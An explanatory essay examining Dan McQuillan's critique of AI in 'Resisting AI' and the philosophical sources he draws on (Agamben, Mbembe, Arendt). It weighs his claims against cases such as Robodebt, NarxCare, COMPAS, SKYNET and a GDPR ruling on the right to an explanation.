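# The thinkers behind Dan McQuillan's critique of AI: Agamben, Arendt, Mbembe, Haraway, Barad and Illich

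## McQuillan's argument and his account of machine learning

Dan McQuillan is a Senior Lecturer in Critical AI at Goldsmiths, University of London. In *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that artificial intelligence, as states and companies now use it, does harm that better engineering will not remove, and that people should organise to resist it. He takes his main concepts from six thinkers: the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, the political theorists Hannah Arendt and Achille Mbembe, the feminist theorists of science Donna Haraway and Karen Barad, and the social critic Ivan Illich. He uses Agamben, Mbembe and Arendt to describe what AI does to people, Haraway and Barad to explain what kind of knowledge it produces, and Arendt and Illich to set out what should replace it.

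McQuillan studied physics at Oxford and earned a doctorate in experimental particle physics at Imperial College London. According to the biography for his Duke University talk, *Resisting AI*, he then worked with people with learning disabilities, built websites with asylum seekers and worked in digital roles at Amnesty International and the NHS. He has also been AI co-lead of the Centre for Sociodigital Futures, a publicly funded research centre. In 2026–27 he is helping to organise *Yet Another Machine for Producing Gods* (2026), a Goldsmiths seminar whose members read technical documents on AI alongside critical philosophy.

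In *Resisting AI*, McQuillan argues that institutions short of money use AI to sort people, deciding whom to help, whom to watch and whom to turn away. The results, he says, follow existing inequalities but look like neutral mathematics, which makes them hard to dispute, and in a crisis they make authoritarian answers easier to reach. Goldsmiths, in its notice of the book, summarises the argument as a claim that AI is harmful by nature. McQuillan is more careful about fascism. As Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024) points out in a review, McQuillan adopts the historian Roger Griffin's definition of fascism as "palingenetic ultranationalism", a nationalism that promises rebirth, and says only that AI "lends itself to 'fascization'". He proposes a network of people's councils, where those affected by automated decisions can contest them. He expects little from reform because he regards AI as one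 of the "technosocial infrastructures with an established momentum", a phrase Nathan Schneider quotes in his review of the book.

McQuillan has drawn on more of these thinkers over eleven years. In *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015) he took up Agamben's state of exception, in which the state suspends law and goes on acting. In *Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative* (2016) he added conviviality, Illich's term for a society whose tools people can use freely and on their own terms, and a feminist criticism of the scientific "view from above". In 2018 he drew on Arendt in an article proposing people's councils, and in another, *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism*, he described data science as "an organising idea" as well as a method. The chapter *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021) widened the criticism to modern habits of abstraction in general. His 2022 book also uses Mbembe's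 necropolitics, power that works by deciding who may live and who faces death. *Logic* magazine ran an adapted extract, *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022). Since 2025 he has focused on decomputing, a programme for reducing society's reliance on large-scale computation. He has set it out in the talks *Decomputing as Resistance* (2025) and *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum* (2026) and in a preprint, *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026).

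### Fitting a line to tumours

In most of these texts McQuillan has one kind of system in mind, which he explained in 2018 with a chart of tumours. Each tumour is a dot. Its position shows the tumour's size and density, as measured on a scan, and its colour shows the doctors' eventual diagnosis (red for malignant, green for benign). The colours overlap a little. A program receives the measurements and diagnoses and has to find a line, called the decision boundary, that separates red from green as well as possible. It tries a line, measures how far the resulting classifications are from the real diagnoses, moves the line to reduce the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. It then classifies each new tumour by the side of the line on which it falls. Some will fall on the wrong side, as false positives (benign tumours classified as malignant) or false negatives (malignant tumours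 classified as benign).

McQuillan had given the mathematics two years earlier. The features x (here size and density) go into a function f, whose output should match the known outcome y. The weights on the features are the parameters θ. Because the training data stay fixed, the cost J depends on the weights alone, and learning means finding the θ at which J(θ) is lowest. For a yes-or-no outcome he points to logistic regression, in which f is a probability. In its standard form, for the tumours, it looks like this:

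p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₀ + θ₁ · size + θ₂ · density))

Here p is the estimated probability of malignancy. A malignant tumour adds −log p to J and a benign one adds −log(1 − p), so a confident wrong answer raises J sharply. The boundary is the straight line where the sum in the inner brackets is zero and p is one half. To minimise J, the program uses gradient descent. It finds the small change in the weights that lowers J fastest, makes that change, and repeats. McQuillan compares this to a blind mountaineer going down into a crater step by step, except that the crater has as many dimensions as there are weights.

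The same procedure gives a risk score for a person if the columns of data hold phone records or arrests. People still have to decide what to do with the score, including the threshold for acting on it, and the minimisation does not test whether they chose well. A hospital that fears missing a cancer might recall every patient with p above 0.1 and accept many false alarms, while another might wait for 0.5.

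The procedure also doesn't explain why dense tumours tend to be malignant, if they do. McQuillan grants that scientists fit lines to points too, but they do so in search of a mechanism, and a quantity such as mass or energy is already tied to many other experiments. An engineer who builds a machine-learning system is much freer to pick and construct features, and the program will produce the least bad fit whether or not any cause links those features to the outcome. By 2021 McQuillan was describing statistics as "realist", because statisticians try to model an underlying truth, and machine learning as "instrumentalist", because it aims only at predictions that hold up on test data.

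A correlation that holds up on new scans is useful whatever explains it, and may be enough for a radiologist. But problems arise when the world changes and no longer matches the training data, a danger McQuillan raises himself, or when the labels are worse than they look. A biopsy can establish whether a tumour is malignant, but police records are a less reliable measure of crime because they also reflect whom officers chose to stop and arrest. A model trained on those records will reproduce those choices. The tumour chart is therefore an easy case, and McQuillan's criticism is strongest when applied to data about people.

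### From a score to its consequences

Anyone can read the fitted weights of a model with two features. Models become opaque when they have hundreds or thousands of features, and the most opaque are neural networks, in which layers of simple units each add up weighted signals from the layer before. During training, the program passes the error backwards through the layers and corrects the weights, so that the network develops features no engineer specified. McQuillan's example in 2018 was FaceNet, a Google system that recognised faces with 99.63% accuracy on a standard collection of more than 13,000 photographs, compared with between 97.53% and 99.20% for people. Engineers can inspect every weight in such a network, so he does not call it a black box, but they have great difficulty turning the weights into a reason that a person could accept or dispute.

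He also describes a more ordinary kind of opacity. Companies and agencies keep their models secret, and the officials who act on the results usually know nothing about the choices behind them. McQuillan moves quickly between the two kinds of opacity, but they call for different remedies. A court could order a firm to disclose a simple model, and the defendant might learn something from it, but disclosing several million weights would not help much.

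Pre-emption means acting on a prediction about someone before the predicted event happens. McQuillan takes the idea from work on big data and due process, which defines pre-emptive predictions as those "intentionally used to diminish a person's range of future options". His best example is from Chicago, where an algorithm drew up a "heat list" of 420 people likely to be involved in a shooting, based on factors such as previous arrests and known associates. A police commander visited them at home to warn them, whether or not they had done anything new. At least one man worried that his neighbours would take him for an informer. When critics said that the list discriminated against Black residents, officials pointed to the mathematics.

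McQuillan's other recurring example, the American no-fly list, is weaker evidence about machine learning. Officials add people to the list on suspicion, and travellers usually find out they are on it when they try to board. In 2022 he used it as a prototype and said that AI would add suspicions drawn from statistical correlation. The case shows what exclusion without explanation is like, but also that a government can exclude people this way without any algorithm.

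A prediction can also produce the data that appears to confirm it. If police patrol a district because a model marks it as dangerous, they will record more offences there, and those records will train the next version. McQuillan calls AI "performative" because acting on its predictions makes the world fit its categories more closely.

A score has no effect until someone acts on it. McQuillan calls the arrangement that makes people act a *dispositif*, a term from the French philosopher Michel Foucault that is usually translated as "apparatus". Foucault meant a mix of institutions, laws, buildings, administrative measures and scientific statements, and the relations among them. McQuillan applies the term to the British government's "troubled families" programme. Officials identified about 40,000 families through fields in their databases. Each family got a keyworker to move the adults into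 work and the children back into school, under a payment-by-results scheme. The agencies' actions then became new data about the family and a basis for the next intervention. The database, the keyworker, the payment rule and the phrase "troubled family" are all parts of the apparatus in Foucault's sense.

The clearest illustration in McQuillan's later work is NarxCare, an American database that scores patients' risk of overdosing on medicines. McQuillan reports that it has counted opioids and sedatives prescribed for sick dogs against their owners, because vets write the prescriptions in the owner's name, and that hospitals and doctors have refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. Many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult such databases or face professional sanctions, and the system also analyses doctors' own prescribing, so a doctor who doubts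 a score still has good reason to obey it. Better data could fix the mistake about the dogs, but it would not remove this pressure.

Some disputes have no technical solution. The US company Northpointe sold software that scores defendants awaiting trial on their risk of reoffending. It defended the scores as fair because white and Black defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Among those who scored 7, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 42% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 22% of white defendants. Both sets of figures are correct. Where one group has a higher re-arrest rate, a score that means the same for both groups will place more of that group's members above the threshold, including more who would never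 have reoffended. No adjustment can satisfy both standards while the rates differ, and the rates themselves may reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. McQuillan concludes that people have to settle such questions by arguing about values, which is part of his case for councils.

### The objection about technical depth

Stürmer and Carrigan reviewed the book for the *LSE Review of Books* in 2023. According to the summary at the head of their review, the book "lacks a detailed technical analysis" to support its claims about social effects. In the review itself, they praise its "brilliantly clear explanations" of machine learning but object that it does not connect them to its politics. McQuillan calls AI "an upgrade to the existing bureaucratic order". They reply that, in that case, he is mostly repeating twentieth-century criticism of bureaucracy, and that the link between fascism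 and AI in particular is "tenuous".

McQuillan's articles would answer a charge that he leaves out technical detail. His 2016 article covers cost functions, gradient descent, overfitting and feature selection, and in 2015 he discussed database design, arguing that newer databases without fixed tables let agencies query their data in ways nobody had planned for. In *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism* he also holds that one must examine the algorithmic methods of data science to understand it. Cabello Fernández-Delgado singles out the book's first chapter, on how the computation works, for praise.

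The reviewers' complaint that McQuillan does not link the mathematics to fascism is harder to answer. Nothing in J(θ) points towards fascism, and officials can do much of what he describes with simpler tools. Australian social security law treats a computer program's decision as a decision by the responsible Secretary, and under it the Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded repayments from thousands of welfare claimants, who then had to prove that they did not owe the money. McQuillan cites the scheme as a case of algorithmic government, but it involved no machine learning. It averaged people's annual income over fortnights and treated the discrepancies as debts. His best answer is the idea of "resonance" in *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid*. Bureaucracies already classify and rank people, so a technique that does this cheaply, at great scale and with the prestige of science will strengthen what they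 already do. That is plausible, but it makes AI an amplifier of bureaucracy rather than a distinct cause of fascism, so the reviewers are right on that point.

### Classifiers and general-purpose models

McQuillan's main texts describe classifiers built before 2022. Schneider observes that the book came before ChatGPT, and suspects that many readers will not recognise their own experience with chatbots in its account. Engineers still train general-purpose models by minimising a loss, at first the error in predicting the next piece of text, but the output is no longer limited to a fixed set of labels, as it was in the tumour example. These models can write working software and mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

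Several of McQuillan's claims depend on the older picture of machine learning. In 2018 he wrote that the machine "does not think at all" and merely minimises a function, and in 2021 that machine learning expresses any situation as a fixed set of possible outcomes. These claims describe a spam filter well, but they do not fit a system that produces a long argument whose every step a separate program can verify, because the argument's validity does not depend on its resemblance to past data. Large models are also more opaque than earlier ones, since their weights are harder to interpret, but in mathematics a result can be verified without knowing how the model reached it.

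His claims about institutions do not depend on the older picture of machine learning. Arrest records remain a poor measure of crime even if a more capable model analyses them. The conflict between Northpointe and ProPublica is a matter of arithmetic. A claimant who has to disprove a debt is in the same position whether a spreadsheet, a classifier or a language model produced it. A more capable system might even make matters worse, because officials will be more willing to defer to a system that is usually right.

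McQuillan has so far been dismissive of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. As Stürmer and Carrigan note, he has called chatbots "bullshit engines". At Duke, he added that generative AI makes work more precarious and that its data centres do growing environmental damage. In his March 2026 talk, he described AI as "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims". That is wrong as a general statement about what the systems can do. He may mean the promise that AI will repair public services and failing economies, since he goes on to call it "a fake solution to real crises". Success in mathematics is not evidence for or against that promise.

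McQuillan's most useful case from the newer period is in his essay *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, which discusses the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body of the second Trump administration. Its staff had 30 days to review 76,000 Department of Veterans Affairs contracts, and they gave the job to an ordinary language model. They instructed it in writing to mark contracts for diversity programmes as "munchable", meaning fit for cancellation, and to spare infrastructure that directly supported patient care. McQuillan objects that a language model "literally understands nothing" and so could not judge how a hospital's services depend on one another. That objection weakens as models improve. But the staff had decided in advance which kinds of contract should go, and a model that read the contracts more accurately would have carried out that decision more thoroughly.

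## Agamben and Mbembe: suspended law and exposure to death

In 2015 McQuillan used Agamben's term "state of exception", which refers to the suspension of law in an emergency, to describe decisions that people have to obey without being able to challenge the reasons behind them. By 2022 he had added a harsher term from Mbembe, "necropolitics", which refers to the power to decide who lives and who dies.

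### Agamben on law and its force

Many constitutions let a government set aside ordinary rights in an emergency. In *State of Exception* (2005 in English), Agamben argues that a law can then stay valid while nobody applies it, and that orders that are not laws can bind people as if they were. His model is the Roman *iustitium*, a standstill of the law that the Senate could bring about when it judged the republic to be in danger. Magistrates could then kill citizens without the popular judgment that the law normally required. Agamben says that such a magistrate neither carried out the law nor broke it. His main modern case is Nazi Germany, where a decree of 28 February 1933 suspended the constitution's articles on personal liberty for the regime's whole twelve years. The constitution remained, with a second, unofficial structure of power beside it.

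Lawyers have long used "force of law" to describe government decrees that are as binding as statutes. Agamben infers that this binding effect can be separated from the law itself. In a state of exception the separation is complete, leaving what he calls "a force of law without law".

People caught in this condition are reduced to bare life. Agamben had developed the term in an earlier book, *Homo Sacer*, from a figure in Roman law whom anyone could kill without committing murder. His example in 2005 is the detainees at Guantánamo Bay, who were neither prisoners of war nor accused of a crime under American law, so no legal category covered them. In 2008 the US Supreme Court partly restored their legal protection by ruling that they could challenge their imprisonment in court.

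The legal scholar Stephen Humphreys (2006) reviewed the book for international lawyers in *Legalizing Lawlessness*. He took it on its own terms and set aside the possible weaknesses of an approach that does without standard legal and empirical research. Those weaknesses matter for McQuillan's purposes, because Agamben gives no test for distinguishing a suspended law from one that officials are simply ignoring.

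### The argument of 2015

McQuillan starts with predictions used to deny people services. The payday lender Wonga collected thousands of data points, some from Facebook, to decide who could borrow. Facebook's software shut out users it classed as having broken the terms of service. McQuillan expected a "personal redlining" to follow, recalculated for each person in real time. Redlining is the American practice of charging more, or refusing service, in poor and often Black districts.

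He then points to the opacity described earlier, which prevents anyone from examining the reasoning. The excluded Facebook user received no real explanation and found no one to appeal to.

Such decisions can bind people as law does, although they are not law. McQuillan contrasts two American cases. In the first, a program built from a dataset of 60,000 crimes helped officials decide how closely to supervise people on parole. It might discriminate, but officials used it within a legal process. The second is the "disposition matrix", the Obama administration's constantly updated database of terrorism suspects, which he connects with the steep rise in drone strikes. He thinks force had separated from law in the second case.

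McQuillan concludes that algorithms will apply "continuous partial states of exception". Unlike a declared emergency, these would have no announcement or end date, and each would affect one part of a person's life, such as access to a loan or a flight. In *Non-Fascist AI*, McQuillan (2019) later concedes that everyday algorithms "will not create a state of emergency per se", but argues that they will keep adjusting people's chances in life and that a far-right government could use the legal gaps they open.

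In the 2015 article, McQuillan argues that privacy and data protection law cannot contain any of this. It may help as a tactic but is "futile as a strategy". He gives two reasons. First, due process requires someone to weigh the evidence openly, and opaque inference rules that out from the start. Second, a state of exception deactivates legal distinctions, including the one between public and private on which privacy law depends. The second reason is circular, because whether these systems create states of exception depends on whether the law can still reach them, which is the point in dispute. The Facebook case shows the problem, because contract law still applied to the excluded user, although it favoured the company.

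Since Agamben holds that law rests on the exception, McQuillan looks for resistance that makes no appeal to law. He finds it in Walter Benjamin's "pure means", action that neither founds a legal order nor preserves one. His examples include eighteenth-century food riots and cryptoparties. The rioters took grain, sold it at a price they thought fair and generally gave the owners the money. At cryptoparties, people teach one another to encrypt their messages.

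### Robodebt: law suspended or law broken?

Australia's robodebt scheme, which McQuillan used as an example in 2018, can serve as a test case because its legal history is now largely complete. From 2015 the welfare agency, Centrelink, used the income averaging described earlier. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including the thirteen when they earned nothing. Centrelink then put the burden of proof on the claimant, who often needed payslips several years old to avoid a debt. In 2020 the government estimated that it would have to refund or cancel 470,000 debts.

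Social security law remained in force, and it required officials to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the issue into open court, but the department did not appeal and kept sending letters. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato, had no valid basis. The government had already seized her tax refund to pay it.

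A later class action settlement provided A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In July 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay claimants a further A$475 million.

Agamben reports that historians have asked whether a court could try the Roman magistrate for homicide once the *iustitium* was over. If the law really had been suspended, no rule applied to the killing when it happened. In Australia the law applied all along. Officials broke it, and other institutions, including the court that judged the debt, enforced it late.

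McQuillan's description still fits the years before the ruling well. Centrelink could take money from people based on a calculation that no statute supported, so the debts had what he later called "the force of the law without being of the law". His claim that legal protection is futile does not fit, because legal action ended the scheme. But that action did not undo all the damage. The Royal Commission heard evidence of suicides among people who had received debt notices.

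### A right to reasons

A recent European case tests the argument about opacity better than Robodebt, whose division by 26 anyone can follow. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the firm had reached its assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

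The court said that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but that the firm might meet its duty by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to see the material and weigh secrecy against disclosure.

McQuillan had argued that opaque inference makes due process impossible from the start. But an engineer can change the inputs to a neural network and record what happens to the output without being able to interpret a single weight. The explanation will be incomplete, though it may be enough to expose a wrong address or an irrelevant criterion. It can't make the criteria just, however. Telling a woman that a higher income would have got her the phone doesn't help her pay for it. This argument is better than the one from opacity, and it doesn't depend on Agamben. McQuillan had already made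 it his main complaint against legal remedies in *Non-Fascist AI*, where he wrote that laws on fairness assume a level playing field and leave "perfectly legal injustices" in place.

Cabello Fernández-Delgado also rejects McQuillan's dismissal of the GDPR. He points to noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings strategic privacy cases, and thinks Meta held back its social network Threads from the EU largely because it feared such litigation. Meta launched Threads there in December 2023, five months after its debut elsewhere, so the law only delayed the launch.

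McQuillan has not softened his view. In the abstract of his 2025 talk on decomputing, he writes that regulatory frameworks have "little traction", and in his essay on the Department of Government Efficiency he observes that court orders "seem unable to undo" the department's pooling of data that agencies had kept apart to prevent abuse. His case is stronger here than it was in 2015. A court can cancel a debt and order a refund, but once officials have copied and combined millions of records, no judge can be sure that every copy is gone. The evidence supports the claim that law often arrives late and repairs only some kinds of harm, but "futile" is too strong.

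### Mbembe on sovereignty and death

Mbembe approaches the state of exception from the colonies. He introduced necropolitics in a 2003 essay and returned to it in a book published in French in 2016 and in English in 2019 (Critical Legal Thinking, *Achille Mbembe*, 2020). In the English text, *Necropolitics* (2020), Mbembe locates sovereignty largely in the capacity "to dictate who is able to live and who must die".

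Mbembe starts from Foucault's account of biopolitics, the modern state's management of a population's health, births and life expectancy. Foucault held that kings had the right to take life or let live, whereas modern states "make live and let die". He explained killing by modern states through racism, which divides a population into those who must live and those who must die. Mbembe doubts that biopolitics is enough to account for politics whose first aim is to kill an enemy, in the name of war, resistance or the war on terror.

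Mbembe draws much of his answer from places that Foucault and Agamben hardly discuss. On the slave plantation, the owner kept people alive for their labour but in a state of injury. In the colony, European rulers could suspend legal guarantees indefinitely in the name of civilisation. Mbembe describes an occupation of Gaza and the West Bank that controls movement and wrecks roads, water supplies and power lines as well as killing people directly. He calls the results "death-worlds", in which large populations live under conditions that make them something like the living dead. In *Necropolitics*, Henao Castro reports Alexander Weheliye's related criticism that Foucault and Agamben both failed to analyse how colonisation invented racial difference.

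Mbembe thus gives McQuillan an account of why the exception falls on some populations far more than on others, which Agamben could not provide. He also makes the exception a concept about killing and mass destruction, which raises the question of how widely it can be applied.

### SKYNET

McQuillan's closest case to Mbembe's original sense is SKYNET, which he wrote about in 2016, before he used the word. SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for finding al-Qaeda couriers, revealed in slides leaked by Edward Snowden. According to McQuillan, analysts took the mobile phone records of 55 million people, showing who called whom, when, for how long and from where, and looked for people whose records resembled those of known couriers. They treated often switching off a handset, or swapping SIM cards, as a sign of evasion.

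The method was a random forest. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about people's data to sort them into groups marked "courier" or "not courier". A forest combines the answers of many such trees, each built from a slightly different random selection of the data. The NSA knew of seven couriers. It used six to train the program and the seventh to test it.

The slides quoted false-positive rates of 0.18% for one version of the program and 0.008% for a better one. Both sound tiny. For 55 million people they give:

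0.0018 × 55,000,000 = 99,000

0.00008 × 55,000,000 = 4,400

Those are the numbers of innocent people the program would mark as couriers. At these settings, it would also miss half of the real ones. If the population contained 100 couriers, the better version would find 50 and wrongly flag 4,400 other people, so about one flagged person in ninety would be a courier. McQuillan cites specialists who argued that the program probably fitted its few examples too closely and that the true error would be far worse. One of the highest-scoring people on the slides was Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera bureau chief whose job involved travelling to meet militants.

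The slides do not show whether or how the results fed into drone strikes. McQuillan acknowledges this and quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA: "We kill people based on metadata." Hayden's admission establishes that phone records helped to select targets, but not whether a SKYNET score ever did or how much other evidence analysts wanted first. Even so, the programme shows how easily a state could expose thousands of people to death through a statistical resemblance.

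### From killing to rationing

In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, McQuillan applies necropolitics to welfare instead of war. He describes it as state power that decides who receives support and also permits the conditions in which others die. He uses the term "organized neglect" for the process by which governments make housing or healthcare scarce and people suffer avoidable harm. AI is then used to ration what is available by ranking people, without addressing the scarcity, and this makes a low rank look like a defect of the person. NarxCare, the overdose score described earlier, has used a history of sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction, so a patient can lose access to painkillers because someone abused her.

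McQuillan's concept of necropolitics differs from Mbembe's. McQuillan defines it as "making live/letting die", which is Foucault's formula for biopolitics, an idea Mbembe found insufficient. A hospital that lets some patients die to keep others alive fits Foucault at least as well. Mbembe's death-worlds give McQuillan some support, because destroying a water supply also kills through living conditions, but Mbembe's example involves an army destroying the supply rather than a ministry cutting a budget. "Social murder", a term in the magazine's subheading for McQuillan's essay, fits his case more closely. Friedrich Engels used it to describe a society knowingly keeping workers in conditions that shorten their lives.

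McQuillan returns to Agamben's bare life in the same essay, applying it to people in the Moria refugee camp in Greece and to migrants whom Britain's health service charges 150% of the cost of treatment. He then predicts a "virtual camp", with exclusion built into routine algorithmic decisions. "Bare life" is an apt term for stateless people in a guarded camp. It fits less well for another of his examples, a citizen rejected by Airbnb's screening software, because that person can still vote, go to court and choose a hotel.

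Little of his evidence from the pandemic concerns AI. British guidance in the first wave would have classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as frail and given them lower priority for ventilators, and some doctors sent disabled people blanket do-not-resuscitate notices. People wrote that guidance, and the body responsible amended it within days after campaigners threatened legal action. McQuillan himself reports that the hundreds of AI tools built to predict Covid made no real difference. In the essay, he mostly forecasts what such rationing would become with better technology.

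McQuillan also discusses ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector used in Chicago, which played a part in a death. Microphones pick up a bang, a program classifies it, an analyst confirms it and police arrive expecting an armed person. In 2021 an officer answering such an alert shot dead Adam Toledo, who was thirteen. McQuillan notes that bodycam footage showed the boy complying. It also showed that he had been holding a gun a moment before. Someone had fired shots, so the classification was correct and better accuracy would not have saved him. The case supports McQuillan's argument because the system sent the officer there in a state of alarm.

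In a review of the book, George (2024) says that its fourth chapter, "Necropolitics", uses Mbembe to trace slavery and colonial hierarchy into present policy, with cases including Greek refugee camps, Polish policies on LGBT people and NarxCare. McQuillan goes on to claim in the chapter that "separation and segregation are the fundamental operations of both AI and eugenics". Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed correlation and regression, were eugenicists. This history is a warning about what eugenicists wanted from statistics, but it does not determine how statistics must be used. Epidemiologists use the same methods to estimate how many people a policy has killed, and McQuillan relies on one such estimate, of 120,000 excess deaths linked to the first years of British austerity.

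### One word for two kinds of harm

A drone operator intends a particular person's death, while an official who refuses a benefit usually does not. Most claimants survive the refusal and can then appeal, as robodebt's victims did. Calling both acts necropolitics hides morally important differences in intention and certainty, as well as the fact that only the refusal can be reversed.

McQuillan answers that a decision to let people die is still a decision about who lives. He describes the most fundamental decision boundary as the one "between those who can live and those who must be allowed to die". He can also point to how both systems distance the official from the person. In 2016 he described how the term "false positive" had moved from spam filters to extrajudicial killing, and warned that automated social policy would bring a similar detachment.

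The answer works when those in charge know that a policy is causing deaths and continue it. A hospital that puts disabled patients last for ventilators is choosing who will die, even if it describes the choice differently. The answer works much less well for a refused loan or a closed account, where death is neither the aim nor a likely result. McQuillan would lose little by using the term only for lethal cases, and his criticism of the others would be more believable.

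McQuillan seems to have moved towards a different word since. The 2025 essay on the Department of Government Efficiency deals with cuts to veterans' healthcare but does not mention necropolitics, and warns instead of "the resurgence of eugenics through welfare and healthcare systems". The abstract of his talk that July also refers to "eugenic solutionism". Eugenics is a stronger accusation because it implies a judgment about which kinds of people a society should have, whereas a government can neglect people through indifference or to save money. Critics who accuse a government of eugenics therefore need evidence of that judgment as well as of the deaths.

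## Arendt: thoughtlessness, totalitarianism and people's councils

McQuillan borrows Arendt's term "thoughtlessness" to explain how officials who refuse a benefit or act on a risk score can cause harm, though they rarely intend it. The term comes from her account of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. McQuillan's proposed remedy, a network of people's councils, also comes partly from Arendt.

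### Eichmann and the failure to think

Arendt went to Jerusalem in 1961 to report on Adolf Eichmann's trial for *The New Yorker*. *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) describes a man whom half a dozen psychiatrists had certified as normal. He said that he would have had a bad conscience only if he had disobeyed orders. He had doubts about mass killing, but lost them at the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where senior civil servants competed to help carry it out. He felt that he was in no position to judge if such people approved.

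Arendt concluded that Eichmann "never realized what he was doing". He knew where the trains went and what happened there. She meant that he almost never looked at his work from the point of view of the people it affected. Christoph Menke, in Public Seminar's *Arendt, Eichmann and Thoughtlessness* (2015), explains thoughtlessness in Arendt's sense as an inability to interrupt the automatic links between situations and opinions, so that a person never considers acting differently. Clever people can be thoughtless in this way, and Arendt did not think Eichmann was stupid. In her 1971 essay *Thinking and Moral Considerations*, she argues that if thinking helps people tell right from wrong, we must be able to demand it of every sane person, however learned or ignorant.

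Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness accounts for only some perpetrators. As Luban explains in *Arendt After Jerusalem*, she called some of the defendants in the later Auschwitz trials monsters and attributed their crimes to sadism. She did not think thoughtlessness excused Eichmann, and she supported his death sentence. She was just as interested in Anton Schmid, a German sergeant who judged for himself under the same regime and saved about 250 Jews before the army executed him.

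Historians have since disputed her portrait of Eichmann. In a 2004 biography, David Cesarani presented him as a man who learned to hate Jews and took part willingly in the genocide, and pointed out that Arendt was not in court when the prosecutor cross-examined him. Bettina Stangneth studied what Eichmann wrote and said among fellow Nazis in Argentina in the 1950s. He told them he would have been satisfied if they had killed all 10.3 million Jews a Nazi statistician had counted. In a passage quoted by The American Interest (2014), Stangneth calls Arendt's description of Eichmann's "inability to think" insupportable.

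Arendt's defenders reply that a fanatic can be thoughtless. An essay reposted as *More Than You Want To Know* raises the possibility that Eichmann was both a convinced Nazi and banal. This defends the concept of thoughtlessness but not all of Arendt's description of Eichmann, because she wrote that he was no fanatical antisemite. Her book also describes officials at the Ministry of Transport who found the railway wagons and kept the deportation trains from clashing with other timetables. Some of them may have been good examples of thoughtlessness even if Eichmann was not. McQuillan needs only the concept and evidence that officials today behave this way.

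### Everyday fascist thinking

In *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism*, McQuillan applies Arendt's term "thoughtlessness" to staff who act on scores they cannot question. His example is a social worker who receives a prediction that parents will abuse their child and has no time to reflect on it. He expects such staff to become indifferent to the consequences of what they do, though he adds that "we are not concerned here with fascism per se". He also suggests that when nobody can understand an algorithm's judgment, people are "in some way released" from accountability. Arendt would have resisted that suggestion, as she rejected the defence that Eichmann was a cog in a machine. A social worker who can't see how a score arose can still ask what acting on it will do to the family.

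The social worker may also have thought about it and followed the score out of fear, like the doctors described earlier who follow NarxCare under threat of professional sanctions. Those doctors need protection from sanctions more than encouragement to think.

A year later, in *Non-Fascist AI*, McQuillan dropped the disclaimer about fascism. He defines thoughtlessness as an inability to criticise instructions, a lack of reflection on consequences and a belief that one is carrying out "a correct ordering". He calls it "a form of everyday fascist thinking", even where no far-right regime is involved. He wrote the essay for a collection on non-fascist living, which may explain the change of emphasis. In support, he argues that AI creates habits among officials and gaps in the law that a far-right government could use.

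That argument supports a weaker claim, that thoughtlessness is one of the conditions fascists could exploit. A fascist government needs officials who don't ask questions, but a badly run tax office needs them too. The definition of fascism that McQuillan adopted in 2022 also includes a violent promise of national rebirth, which a clerk processing risk scores need not believe in. McQuillan is more careful in the introduction to *Resisting AI*, writing that the book is "not saying that AI is fascist".

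He could have supported the stronger claim with *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt's study of Nazism and Stalinism, but he takes nothing directly from it in these texts. In his articles he cites *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, *The Human Condition* and a collection of her essays. In the book's introduction, he relies on the historians Griffin and Robert Paxton for his discussion of fascism.

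McQuillan could also have used the account of total domination in *Origins*, which Arendt describes as a series of steps. The regime first puts people outside the law, by taking away their citizenship or sending them to camps when they have committed no offence. It then makes conscience useless, for instance by forcing prisoners to choose which of them will die, and finally destroys their capacity to do anything unexpected. She also argues that people without a state have lost the "right to have rights", because no government is obliged to hear them. This would have helped McQuillan discuss the asylum seekers in his later work, whereas thoughtlessness only describes the officials who deal with them. But *Origins* would also have limited his argument, because Arendt regarded totalitarianism as a new form of government that ruled by terror and by an ideology claiming to explain all of history,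 and a welfare office that ranks claimants has neither.

Ziarek's *Against Digital Worldlessness* applies an argument from an essay Arendt wrote in the 1950s to big data. Arendt thought that people who no longer shared a common world would accept calculation in place of common sense, because logic doesn't depend on anyone else's agreement. Her argument explains better than the comparison with Eichmann why an official might trust a number over the person sitting opposite.

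### Thoughtless machines and thoughtless people

McQuillan applies the word to AI as well as to people. In his 2018 article on people's councils he wrote of machine learning's "utterly thoughtless feats of classification", and in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (2023) of the "thoughtless optimisations" of AI's internal models. By contrast, *The Political Affinities of AI* (2019) says that AI "encourages thoughtlessness", which places the failure in the people who use it.

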